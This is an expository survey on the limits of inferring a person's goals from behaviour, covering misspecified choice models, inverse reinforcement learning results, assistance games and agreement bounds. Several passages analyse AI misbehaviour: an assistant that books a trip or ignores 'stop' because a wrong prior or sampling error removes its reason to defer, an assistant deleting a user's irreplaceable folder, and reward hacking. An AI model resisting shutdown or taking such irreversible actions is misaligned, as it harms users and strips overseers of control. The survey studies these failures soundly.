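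The obstacle is computation, not a lack of evidence. Suppose an automaton has 100 states and two possible inputs, and gives a yes/no response to each sequence of inputs. By a standard bound, we can be 99% confident that any automaton of that size that fits about 20,000 randomly drawn examples will correctly predict at least 95% of further examples from the same source. An observer with unlimited computing power could therefore learn to predict it from that many examples. Finding an automaton that fits them is hard, because there are about 10⁴³⁰ to choose from.

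The observer can do much better if she can choose the inputs herself. Angluin showed in 1987 that an observer can learn any single automaton in polynomial time if she can ask how it responds to any input sequence and receives a counterexample whenever her current model is wrong. The questions let the observer test whether two histories leave the automaton in the same state, by continuing both in the same way and comparing the responses.

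Questions alone aren't always enough to learn how an automaton behaves. An automaton that responds only to one particular sequence of 40 binary inputs needs only about 42 states, but the observer may have to try over a trillion sequences to find the right one. If she has random examples instead of counterexamples, her model will usually be right about sequences like those examples, but it may never include the one that triggers a response.

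Some agents remain hard to learn even when the learner can ask questions. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, prove this for logical formulas and for combinations of automata, under similar cryptographic assumptions. An agent that acts only when many simple rules all allow it can therefore be unpredictable in practice, although each rule would be easy to learn separately. Twenty rules with ten states each have up to 10²⁰ joint states.

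The guard and the automaton would respond the same way whoever was asking. In matching pennies, however, Ann can test Ben only by making a move, and Ben learns from that move too. Foster and Young attribute their result to this feedback, because the move Ann makes based on her prediction may cause Ben to change his behaviour.

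## What happens when the model of the agent is wrong?

An observer can compute the posterior exactly and still be badly wrong about someone's goal. Suppose a person has either goal A or goal B, with equal priors, and takes five steps. At each step the person chooses between a move that suits A and one that suits B, and always picks the first. If the better move is worth one unit more, each step multiplies the odds in favour of A by e^β. An observer who assumes β is 2 computes odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. If the person is much less careful and the true β is 0.2, the correct odds are only 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.73.

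A rough calculation with the right β would have been better. The table shows the average penalty when A is the true goal 73% of the time. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true goal, which is also used to train neural networks.

| Observer | Probability given to A | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Right β, exact calculation | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Right β, answer 0.2 too low | 0.53 | 0.67 |
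| Right β, answer 0.2 too high | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| No calculation at all | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| β assumed to be 2, exact calculation | 0.99995 | 2.69 |

Even an observer who ignores the evidence and answers "one half" does better than one who calculates perfectly with β at 2.

The observer could not detect the error from these actions. A person with β at 2 makes the better move 88% of the time, and a person with β at 0.2 makes it 55% of the time. Five steps in a row towards the same goal are therefore nearly eight times as probable if β is 2, so checking how well the model predicts the actions would support the wrong value. Allowing for uncertainty about β would help more. An observer who initially considered 2 and 0.2 equally likely would end up with odds of about 31 to 1 in favour of that goal, instead of 22,000 to 1.

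In this example, the wrong β only makes the observer too confident. Over many steps she would still settle on the right goal, because even a careless person makes the better move more often than not. Other errors lead the observer to the wrong goal however long she watches. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person in a grid world who can go to a reward at the top or the bottom. The person looks at most four steps ahead, so notices only the bottom reward and walks there. An observer who assumes the usual choice rule concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

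The same paper compares two ways of inferring rewards from simulated people with various kinds of irrationality, in random decision problems and in a driving task. One used the correct model of each person's irrationality, and the other always assumed the choice rule with β at 10. Assuming the wrong model hurt the inference far more than the irrationality did. When the observer knew how a person was irrational, the irrationality sometimes made her rewards easier to infer.

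### Every goal fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate how a person plans from what she wants. This limits an obvious remedy for a wrong model of the agent, which is to infer both together. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all her skill and biases. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, and ask which planner and reward function produced it.

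Any reward function could have produced the observed policy, because there is always some planner that turns it into that policy. The table gives four explanations for why a woman makes tea every morning.

| What she wants | How she plans | What a helper who believed this might do |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Well | Make tea |
| To avoid tea | As badly as possible | Hide the tea |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine, whatever the rewards | Nothing |
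| To make each of these movements | One step at a time | Let her make it herself |

All four predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching this woman in more kitchens won't distinguish them. In Ng and Russell's method, by contrast, watching an optimal agent in enough different environments removes some of the ambiguity.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an informal account of the result, compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data can change the theories' relative probability, but the difference doesn't matter in practice because we can use either for prediction. The differences between the four rows do matter to someone who wants to help the woman, because the rows call for different actions.

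Armstrong and Mindermann also describe how much a helper could lose by acting without any assumption about her planning. Suppose tea and cereal can each be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. A helper who serves tea loses 2 in the worst case, when tea is worth −1 and cereal 1. Choosing by coin toss limits the worst-case expected loss to 1. No strategy can guarantee a loss below half the largest possible loss, according to a theorem they take from Everitt and colleagues.

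### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose the shortest program that generates everything the woman would do is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that explain her behaviour can also generate it, so together they need about a million bits too. The explanation that she wants nothing and follows a routine needs the same million bits plus a short addition, which makes it one of the simplest available.

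A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, and how serious they are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planning would have to include many such effects. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that her behaviour doesn't determine where her preferences end and her biases begin, and that this account therefore needs information that isn't in the policy. Their evidence is that people disagree about what is rational, both within and between cultures, and that nobody has found a simple rule despite a very long search.

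Another part of their argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the sign of every reward in the sensible explanation, and having the planner switch the signs back before planning as usual, produces the same behaviour, mistakes included. The program is hardly any longer.

A small difference in length could still matter. If the reversal takes 20 extra bits, a prior that halves the probability for every additional bit makes the original explanation about a million times as probable. However, the lengths depend on the programming language, and in some languages the reversed explanation is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their informal theorem fails in some languages, and that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. If we choose a language because it gives sensible explanations of people, we are already assuming something about people.

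Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that goal inference is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Since observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations can't produce this agreement alone, people must share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

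### Would unlimited computing power help?

In what AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. NP-hardness, sampling error and the computation needed for nested beliefs no longer matter, but Christiano still considers the problem wide open.

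He argues that an assistant with a perfect model of an expert's behaviour can copy her but can't do better, because improving on her decisions requires knowing which of them were mistakes. For example, a program that copies a club chess player also copies her blunders. We can recognise the blunders because we know she wants to win, but we couldn't learn that just by predicting her moves more accurately. A model can predict a move equally well whether it treats the move as a mistake or as something she wanted to do.

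The inferred goals therefore depend mostly on the model of mistakes, which in existing methods is usually just random noise. Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of rationality is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He also thinks that progress in cognitive science may show that the question isn't well defined.

Christiano concedes that current methods work in narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He thinks they can work for driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He doesn't claim to prove that the broader problem is unsolvable, and Armstrong and Mindermann show only that it can't be solved without assumptions. Neither argument establishes how strong those assumptions have to be.

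### Adding assumptions and other kinds of data

A researcher can build known biases into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues, who use Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences together with biases such as planning only a few steps ahead. An observer of the short-sighted walker could then consider that she might not have noticed the reward at the top. This helps only with biases someone has thought to include.

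The observer can also use evidence other than choices, and the simplest way to get it is to ask. If the woman in the kitchen says that she wanted tea but thinks the kettle is broken, the observer won't conclude that she prefers cereal. But speaking is also behavior, and a planner that always works against her interests could make her say that she likes tea when she hates it. So the observer has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This is usually safe, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

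An observer can also learn how a person plans from tasks in which the goal is known. Suppose the observer in the first example gives the person a goal and counts the steps that suit it. If β is 0.2, about 55 out of 100 will. The estimate of β is then 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.2. This is enough to rule out a β of 2, which would have led to about 88 suitable steps. Reducing the standard error to 0.04 would take 2,500 steps. The method assumes that people plan equally well for their own goals and for goals they are given.

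If the observer never knows the goal, she can start by assuming that the person is roughly rational, then fit a flexible model of the planner to the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of this approach a promising first try. The approach should work best when the person is close to rational.

### Which errors in the choice model matter?

None of these approaches produces a perfect model, so the observer needs to know which errors she can tolerate. A wrong β is harmless if she only wants to rank the options and is free to infer rewards of any size. If she assumes 2 when the true value is 0.2, she will infer rewards a tenth of their true size, but the same plan will still be best. In the first example, she had fixed the values of the moves in advance, so the wrong β made her odds wrong instead.

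Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study these questions in general. Their *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) aims to describe exactly which departures from each standard choice model are harmless. Their *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a wide class of choice models isn't robust to wrong assumptions about the effects of actions or how much the person discounts the future. This class includes every model that, like the usual choice rule, derives behaviour from the optimal values of the actions.

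The first of these errors can mislead someone observing a driver who chooses between a motorway and a back road. A clear motorway is worth 8 to her, a jammed one 0, and the back road 5. She knows the motorway is jammed half the time, so it is worth 4 on average. With β at 1, she takes the back road 73% of the time. From this, an observer who knows the values of the back road and of a jam correctly infers that the motorway is worth 4 on average. But if he believes it is jammed only 10% of the time, he concludes that a clear motorway is worth 4 / 0.9, or about 4.4. He will then recommend the back road even when he knows the motorway is clear.

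A wrong discount factor has a similar effect. Suppose a person gets a reward of 9 for entering a room and −10 one step later. If she values the next step at 0.9 of the present one, the two rewards cancel and don't affect her behaviour, so an observer who assumes this discount factor can't tell whether she has them. If the true factor is 0.99, the pair is worth 9 − 9.9 = −0.9, and someone with these rewards would have a reason to avoid the room. The observer may therefore attribute to her a reward function that would make her avoid a room she doesn't mind.

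A result of this kind shows that some reward functions lead to mistakes, but not how common or large they are. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that a very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards.

When an action is rare, a small error in the model of the agent can cause a large error in the inferred goals. Suppose a cook follows the choice rule with β = 1 and dislikes burns so much that she would choose to touch a hot pan at only one meal in a million. Under this rule, touching it is worth about 13.8 less to her than not touching it. But she also touches it by accident at one meal in a thousand. An observer whose model leaves out accidents infers a difference of only about 6.9. The accidents change her behaviour by a tenth of a percentage point but halve the inferred harm.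 If she disliked burns even more, the observer's estimate would barely change, so the error can grow without limit.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also find that small biases chosen to do the most damage can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. But they identify assumptions under which this error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They consider this the more important result, because it means better models of people would lead to better inferences.

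In the cook's case, it would be enough to require that both options always have a probability of at least 1%. Changing a probability by a tenth of a percentage point could then change the inferred difference by only about 0.1. But people touch a hot pan at fewer than one meal in a hundred, so the requirement doesn't hold, and the actions that people almost never take are often the ones that matter most to them.

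Hong and colleagues report that tests on discrete and continuous control tasks, using both simulated and human data, support their theory. Their two findings are compatible because one concerns the worst possible bias and the other assumes that some biases don't occur. A particular person's biases may or may not meet the assumptions.

### Keeping every reward that fits

When many reward functions explain the same behaviour, an observer can report the whole feasible set instead of choosing one. This set contains every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that learning it can require seeing what the person does in every state, even when a few known features determine the rewards.

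Suppose a man visits a million cafés equally often, and the only unknown is the value he places on sugar in his coffee, which lies between −1 and 1. If he takes sugar everywhere, any value from 0 to 1 makes his behaviour optimal. If he refuses it in just one café, only 0 does. An observer who has to identify exactly which values make his behaviour optimal must therefore check every café.

Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how much reward the person would lose, compared with the best possible behaviour, if a given reward function were the true one. If sugar is worth 1 to the man, his one refusal loses him an average of a millionth per coffee, so that value remains almost perfectly compatible with what he does. In their own example, someone eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. One reward function gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1, and another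 gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1. The feasible set excludes both, although the first has a loss of 0.01 and the second a loss of 1.

Their algorithm takes a proposed reward function and checks whether its loss is below a chosen threshold. It estimates the person's performance from demonstrations, and the best possible performance by exploring the environment. When d known features describe the environment, the number of exploratory runs grows roughly with d²/ε², where ε is the allowed error, and with the fifth power of the number of steps per run, but doesn't depend on the number of states.

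The guarantee assumes that the person acts optimally or that the observer knows a range for how far she falls short. Even then, a compatible reward function may not be the true one. If the muffin is worth 0.99, choosing it loses 0.01 whether the cake or the soup is worth 1, so the best meal can differ between two equally compatible reward functions.

### Choosing one reward to stand for the rest

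An observer who has to act may want a single reward function. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose averaging the reward functions that are compatible with the observed behaviour, within certain limits on their size. Averaging over all rewards between −1 and 1 would favour some policies before any data came in, so they set the limits to treat all policies equally. The average then has a simple formula. For an optimal agent, it is 1 for the action she took in each state she visited and 0 for every other action in that state. For two standard models of noisy choice, it depends on the logarithm of the probability that she takes each action.

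The formula for an optimal agent gives the same reward function as the last explanation for the tea-drinker, which was that she wants to make each of these movements. Averaging over everything she might want therefore produces an instruction to copy her, and Christiano expects accurate prediction to take us no further than that. Lazzati and Metelli tried the method in a grid where every arrow moved the agent in the opposite direction from before, and the resulting policies tended to repeat the demonstrated actions. Repeating them would be a mistake if the person had been pressing "right" to reach something on the right.

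For an optimal agent, the observer recovers this average exactly, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations is at least

ln(n/δ) / p

where n is the number of states the agent visits and p is the probability that a single demonstration includes the least visited of them. With 100 states, p at 0.05 and δ at 0.01, this is 185 demonstrations. The bound for a noisy agent is much higher because the observer also has to estimate the probability of each action. With four actions per state, each with a probability of at least 0.05, and an allowed error of 0.5, it comes to about 3.7 million. Both bounds require each demonstration to have at least as many steps as there are states. They also assume that the observer knows which choice model the agent follows, and they limit the distance from the average, not from what the agent really wants.

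The observer can also make the answer unique by fixing one value by convention, such as 0 for doing nothing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a method for this, with bounds on the error from finite data. Its choice model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. The method will therefore return a reward function even for someone who chooses in a completely different way, and a good fit won't show that the model is wrong.

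In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) observe several imperfect people without assuming a formula for how they choose. The method needs only a declared limit on how much each person loses compared with the best possible behaviour. It keeps the reward functions under which every person stays within their limit, so adding a person can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

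The remaining error is provably small if some mixture of these people's behaviour is close to optimal and the declared limits are small. It can also be small when nobody is close to optimal, if the people's behaviour is varied enough to rule out each seriously wrong reward function. In some cases where this method has an arbitrarily small error, two standard alternatives that combine all the data into a single score still have a fixed error. These theorems are about each person's exact long-run behaviour, so estimating it from a finite sample adds further error.

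The declared limits also have to be correct. Suppose tea is worth 0.6, cereal 0.3 and toast 0.1. One cook always makes tea and another always makes cereal, and the observer declares that each loses at most 0.2. The second cook loses 0.3 by making cereal instead of tea, so the observer rules out the true values and can't recover them by watching more cooks.

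## When can an assistant rely on an approximate model of the person it serves?

An assistant can often act well without the exact posterior, because it only has to choose a good action. Suppose its approximate posterior over the person's goals is within total variation distance ε of the exact one, and every outcome's utility is between 0 and 1. Then switching between the two posteriors changes an action's expected utility by at most ε, because it moves at most ε of probability between goals.

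Write U for an action's expected utility under the right posterior and Û for its expected utility under the approximate one. The assistant chooses the action with the highest Û, which may not be the best action. Then

U(best) ≤ Û(best) + ε ≤ Û(chosen) + ε ≤ U(chosen) + 2ε

The first and last steps each allow for an error of ε, and the middle step holds because the assistant preferred the chosen action. Acting on the approximate posterior is therefore at most 2ε worse than acting on the exact one.

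### Low stakes and high stakes

In the breakfast example, the woman wants cereal with a probability of 0.76. A helper whose estimate is off by up to 0.05 still fetches the cereal, so the error makes no difference. Errors matter more when the options are close in probability. If she wants tea with a probability of 0.54 and the helper's estimate is 0.49, he makes cereal and is right 46% of the time instead of 54%, a loss of 0.08, which is just under the limit of 0.10. If a wrong breakfast wastes two minutes, the error wastes about ten seconds on average.

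Suppose an assistant is tidying a user's computer and finds an old folder. There is a 99% chance that she wants it gone, which would save her a minute, and a 1% chance that it holds the only copy of her family photos. Losing those would be as bad for her as losing 10,000 minutes, or about a week. On average, deleting the folder is therefore as bad for her as losing about 99 minutes. An approximate posterior that leaves out the possibility of photos is off by only 0.01 in the probability it gives each case, but an assistant that relies on it will delete the folder.

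The bound still holds here, but utilities between 0 and 1 now cover a range of 10,001 minutes. With ε at 0.05, the bound therefore allows a loss of about 1,000 minutes on a job meant to save one minute. Guaranteeing a loss of at most one minute would require an ε of about 0.00005. Estimating the probability of the photos that accurately takes about a billion posterior samples, by the sampling formula given earlier.

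The assistant has easier options. Deleting the folder is worthwhile only if the probability of the photos is below about 1 in 10,000, so it can examine that one possibility closely and ignore the rest of the posterior. It can also move the folder to the recycle bin. If restoring it would take her two minutes, the best and worst outcomes differ by only three minutes, and the same error of 0.05 would lose her at most 18 seconds.

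The ε in the bound has to include errors in the model of the person as well as errors of computation. In the worst case, the two add up. In the earlier example of five steps towards a goal, assuming a β of 2 instead of 0.2 gave a posterior that was 0.27 away from the right one, even when computed exactly. Adding a sampling error of 0.05 brings the loss allowed by the bound to 0.64. Reducing the sampling error to 0.01 would lower that only to 0.56.

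### Helping while still learning

A person can also help the assistant understand what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) called this situation cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and it is now usually called an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman and a robot cooking together. She wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or a soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). At each step, each adds one ingredient or nothing, and both get a reward of 1 if they make the right dish.

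She now has to consider what the robot will conclude from her actions, which could start the regress of beliefs about beliefs. But because the two share a reward, a single planner can choose in advance both an action for the robot and a rule for the woman, such as "add tomatoes if you want soup, otherwise add bread". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this turns the game into a POMDP, the single-agent model used for the tiger game.

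The difficulty is the number of rules. With four possible actions and six recipes, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible rules for the woman. Combining these with the robot's four actions gives 16,384 choices at each step. With twenty recipes, there are over four trillion choices.

Malik and colleagues' method plans backwards from the end of the game instead of listing the rules, so at each step it already has the robot's response to anything the woman might do. She knows which dish she wants, so the method can calculate the value of each of her actions and pick the best one for each possible dish. It then only has to compare the robot's four actions, and the solution is still optimal.

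With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory. The new method solved the six-recipe problem in about a third of a second. It also works when the person makes mistakes, provided that their choices depend only on how valuable each action is to them, as in the usual choice rule.

In the optimal solution, the woman teaches the robot which dish she wants. She adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich, even though doing nothing would waste time if she were cooking alone. If she had ignored the robot and added bread, the robot's probability that she wanted a sandwich would have risen only from 0.5 to 0.6, because she might have added bread for either dish.

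The robot's success depends on the person teaching it. In simulations with four recipes, the pair made the right dish over 90% of the time when she taught, even if she sometimes chose badly. When she acted as though she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she wasn't. Malik and colleagues found some signs of teaching in real people, but they describe that study as very preliminary.

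For larger games, they also adapt a method that plans only for a sample of the robot's possible beliefs, and they bound its error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, and every possible belief is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of one in the sample. The error bound is then 10, which is also the highest possible total reward, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible error.

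### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world has 1,100 locations, each of which can hold one of ten block types, including air.

Because no algorithm could list all those houses, the assistant's neural network estimates the probability of each block type at each location, which takes only 11,000 numbers. These estimates leave out how the blocks depend on one another. If the walls might be three or four blocks high, every block in the fourth row might get a probability of one half, with no record that either all of them belong there or none do. But the network revises its estimates after every action. When a player broke one block of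 a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

The network also predicts the person's next action. A search procedure uses both predictions to compare possible plans, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess. During training, the search improved the network's own choices so much that the assistant did equally well without searching afterwards.

Training takes far more episodes than people could play, so the assistant practises with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several ways of simulating one. The table shows three of them, with each one's average penalty for mispredicting the actions of people building alone (lower is better).

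| Simulated person | Penalty | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximise reward | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Trained to imitate people | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The near-optimal builder was a poor model of people. The imitator predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The third model predicted almost as well and built at a human pace. Models of this kind generally produced the best assistants. The third model's imitation component was trained on only 18 recorded episodes by five people.

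With this simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3%. In a study with real people, participants rated helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 for the new assistant, 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when building alone.

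The results are impressive for a problem of this size, but they have no approximation guarantee. Mistakes also do little harm in this game. A correct block adds one point and a wrong one subtracts one, so placing a block raises the expected score whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and a player can remove it later. An assistant that was 51% sure of each block could help here, but that confidence would be too low to let it delete folders.

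### When uncertainty is a reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used this framework to ask whether an assistant would let a person switch it off. Suppose an assistant is considering booking a non-refundable trip for the woman. The trip has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Booking it straight away is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant announces the plan and lets her stop it, she will stop it only when it is bad, so announcing it is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

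If the person knows what is good for her, letting her decide is never worse on average than acting without asking or doing nothing, because she picks the better of the two in every case. The assistant benefits from her decision only while it is uncertain about what is good for her. If it were sure she would enjoy a trip, for example, waiting for her decision would gain nothing.

She may also make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. This is better than booking straight away if e is below one third. Suppose she is wrong only 5% of the time, but the assistant models her as wrong 40% of the time. It calculates that deferring is worth 3.2 and books the trip, although deferring would really have been worth 7.4.

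A wrong prior can have the same effect. If the assistant gives zero probability to her disliking the trip, Bayes' rule can never raise it, so when she says "stop", the assistant has to conclude that she made a mistake. A prior of one in a million isn't much better. If she is wrong 5% of the time, each command to stop multiplies the odds that the trip is bad by 19, so the assistant would need five independent commands before cancelling looked worthwhile. In 2018, Ryan Carey published counterexamples to the argument for deference, showing that a wrong prior or a wrong model can remove the assistant's reason to obey.

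A computational error can also remove it. Suppose the assistant's model and prior are both right, but it represents the posterior with ten random samples. There is an 11% chance that none of the samples includes her disliking the trip, in which case the assistant sees no point in asking. Ten samples would miss a possibility with a 1% probability, like the photos, 90% of the time.

### Does it help if the person wants to be understood?

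van Rooij and colleagues studied this by dividing a person's goals into two kinds. Communicative goals are those she wants the observer to recognise, and instrumental goals are whatever else she is trying to achieve. The observer has to find the most probable communicative goals. This is still NP-hard, and so is the person's own task of choosing actions that achieve her instrumental goals and also lead the observer to the right conclusion.

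Inferring what a person is trying to communicate is tractable if she has few instrumental goals and either few communicative goals or an unambiguous signal. A clear signal alone isn't enough, because the observer has to consider each message together with every combination of instrumental goals to work out how probable it is. If a woman points at the kettle while making breakfast, packing a bag and looking for her keys, the gesture may relate to any of these tasks. As with ordinary goal inference, it is doubtful whether low ambiguity helps if it refers to the posterior. A person who wants to be understood can therefore help by pausing other tasks while she signals.

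The person's task is harder than the observer's. Having few goals of both kinds is enough for the observer, but she also needs the sequence of actions to be short, because she may have to search through many sequences to find one that the observer will read correctly. With five possible gestures, there are 125 three-gesture sequences but nearly ten million ten-gesture sequences. A cooperative person therefore takes on some of the computation, which may not reduce the total.

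An assistant can save both itself and the person it serves work by asking a question. Van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues (2020), in *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning*, compared simulated speakers who reason about each other with simpler ones who can signal that they haven't understood. Linguists call such a signal, and the clarification that follows, repair. The simpler speakers could communicate more efficiently because they did less computation, though their conversations were longer. The gain depended heavily on how the repair worked.

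Asking the person questions can save a lot of computation. In the earlier example of twenty yes/no goals, inverse planning took over 1.2 billion search steps. If the assistant first asks five questions and each answer rules out half the remaining combinations, inverse planning takes about 39 million. Finding the best five questions may itself take a lot of computation, but choosing a simple one like "What are you making?" takes almost none.

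Questions also take the person's time. If a wrong breakfast wastes two minutes and a question takes ten seconds, the assistant should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 12. In the breakfast example, with β at 1, it still gives tea a probability of 0.24, so it should ask. With β at 2, it gives tea only 0.04, so it should serve the cereal without asking. An assistant with too high a β will therefore ask too rarely. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the common practice of training chatbots to give single replies that people rate highly also discourages clarifying questions.

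An assistant also cannot count on people to start the repair themselves. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which someone in a conversation initiated repair about every 1.4 minutes. But it also cites a study by Corti and Gillespie in which people initiated repair less often through a text interface, and even less often when they knew they were reading an artificial agent's words.

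### How many messages does agreement take?

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication people and AI systems need to reach agreement. His framework has N agents and M tasks. Each task has D possible states of the world and a function that gives each state a score between 0 and 1. Every agent has a prior over the states and some private information, and reports the score it expects. The agents agree on a task when their expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

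The analysis builds on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if two people have the same prior and their estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. In 2005, Scott Aaronson calculated how many messages they need to exchange to get close to agreement. Whenever one agent's report surprises another, the listener can rule out some states and revise her estimate. With a common prior, these revisions behave like a random walk in steps of about ε. Since the estimates must stay between 0 and 1, the walk can't go on for long. The number of messages grows with 1/(εδ)² but doesn't depend on the number of states.

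Without a common prior, the agents first have to find one. Nayebi proves that they can agree on all M tasks after a number of messages proportional to at most

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

The first term is for finding common priors and the second is for reaching agreement afterwards. The table gives both terms for one person, one assistant and one task, with ε and δ set to 0.1. Each state describes a kitchen by whether each object is put away or left out. The figures ignore constant factors, so only their growth is meaningful.

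| Objects in the kitchen | Finding a common prior | Agreeing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,096 | 1.3 million |
| 20 | 4.2 million | 1.3 million |
| 30 | 4.3 billion | 1.3 million |

The same bound holds if each message says only whether an estimate is high, medium or low.

Nayebi also proves that, for some tasks and priors, any method of communicating needs a number of bits at least proportional to M × N² × log(1/ε), where M is the number of objectives and N the number of agents. This limit grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. For two agents, a thousand objectives and ε at 0.01, it comes to about 27,000 bits, or three kilobytes, before constant factors. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives. But the limit becomes prohibitive only if human values consist of an enormous number of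 separate objectives, which the theorem doesn't show.

A stronger limit does grow with the number of states. It applies to methods that establish a common prior in one particular way and in which no single bit changes anyone's beliefs too abruptly. Nayebi considers these methods a natural class, but a different method might need fewer messages.

All these limits assume agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi also considers agents who can only look up the score of a given state and draw samples from each other's priors. His bound on their running time is exponential in the number of states. Even with a common prior, two agents, one task, and ε and δ both set to one half, the bound is a number with about 19 trillion digits. It is this large partly because he requires the agents' conversation to be hard to distinguish from one between perfect Bayesians. The bound applies to one method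 and doesn't rule out faster ones.

He does prove that methods based on this kind of sampling can need exponentially many samples. In his example, two priors differ only by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the number of states, so the agents need that many samples to find the difference. He takes this to mean that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its objective, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough space of states. But by the decision bound, a difference that small does almost no harm on average unless the stakes are correspondingly large. His practical advice, to concentrate on the states where safety is at risk, doesn't depend on reward hacking being inevitable.

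### What agreement leaves out

The framework requires only that the two agents' estimates be close to each other, so the agents can agree and both be wrong. If the woman and her assistant both expect her to enjoy the trip, their estimates match even if she will hate it.

It also assumes that the agents can score any state. They disagree about which state the world is in, while an assistant that has to infer someone's goals doesn't know how she would score the states. We can represent this uncertainty by making her goals part of the state, but ten yes/no goals multiply the number of states by 1,024.

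The agents are honest too, and each knows what kinds of information the others might have. Nayebi expects strategic misreporting to make agreement harder.

Finally, the woman and the assistant may agree on an expected score but disagree on what to do. Suppose losing the photos scores 0 and every other outcome scores close to 1. The woman knows there is a 1% chance that the photos are in the folder, and the assistant is sure that they aren't. Their expected scores for deleting the folder differ by only 0.01, so they count as agreeing when ε is 0.05, even though she would leave the folder alone and the assistant would delete it. Nayebi notes that the agents could instead exchange estimates of whether an action is the best one, which would reveal this disagreement. He leaves open whether agreeing on specific measures of risk would take less communication.

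## When can an overseer rely on an approximate model of an AI system's goals?

An assistant uses its model of a person to choose its own actions, and an error of ε in the posterior lowers its performance by at most 2ε. An overseer needs a model that predicts the AI system's actions. She has watched the system in one setting and must decide whether to let it work in another, possibly under conditions she has never seen it handle.

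Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what an overseer can conclude about an AI system. They assume in her favour that the system always chooses the action it expects to turn out best, that she knows what counts as a good outcome for it, and that she has unlimited data about what follows each action. She lacks only the system's world model, its internal representation of what its actions cause.

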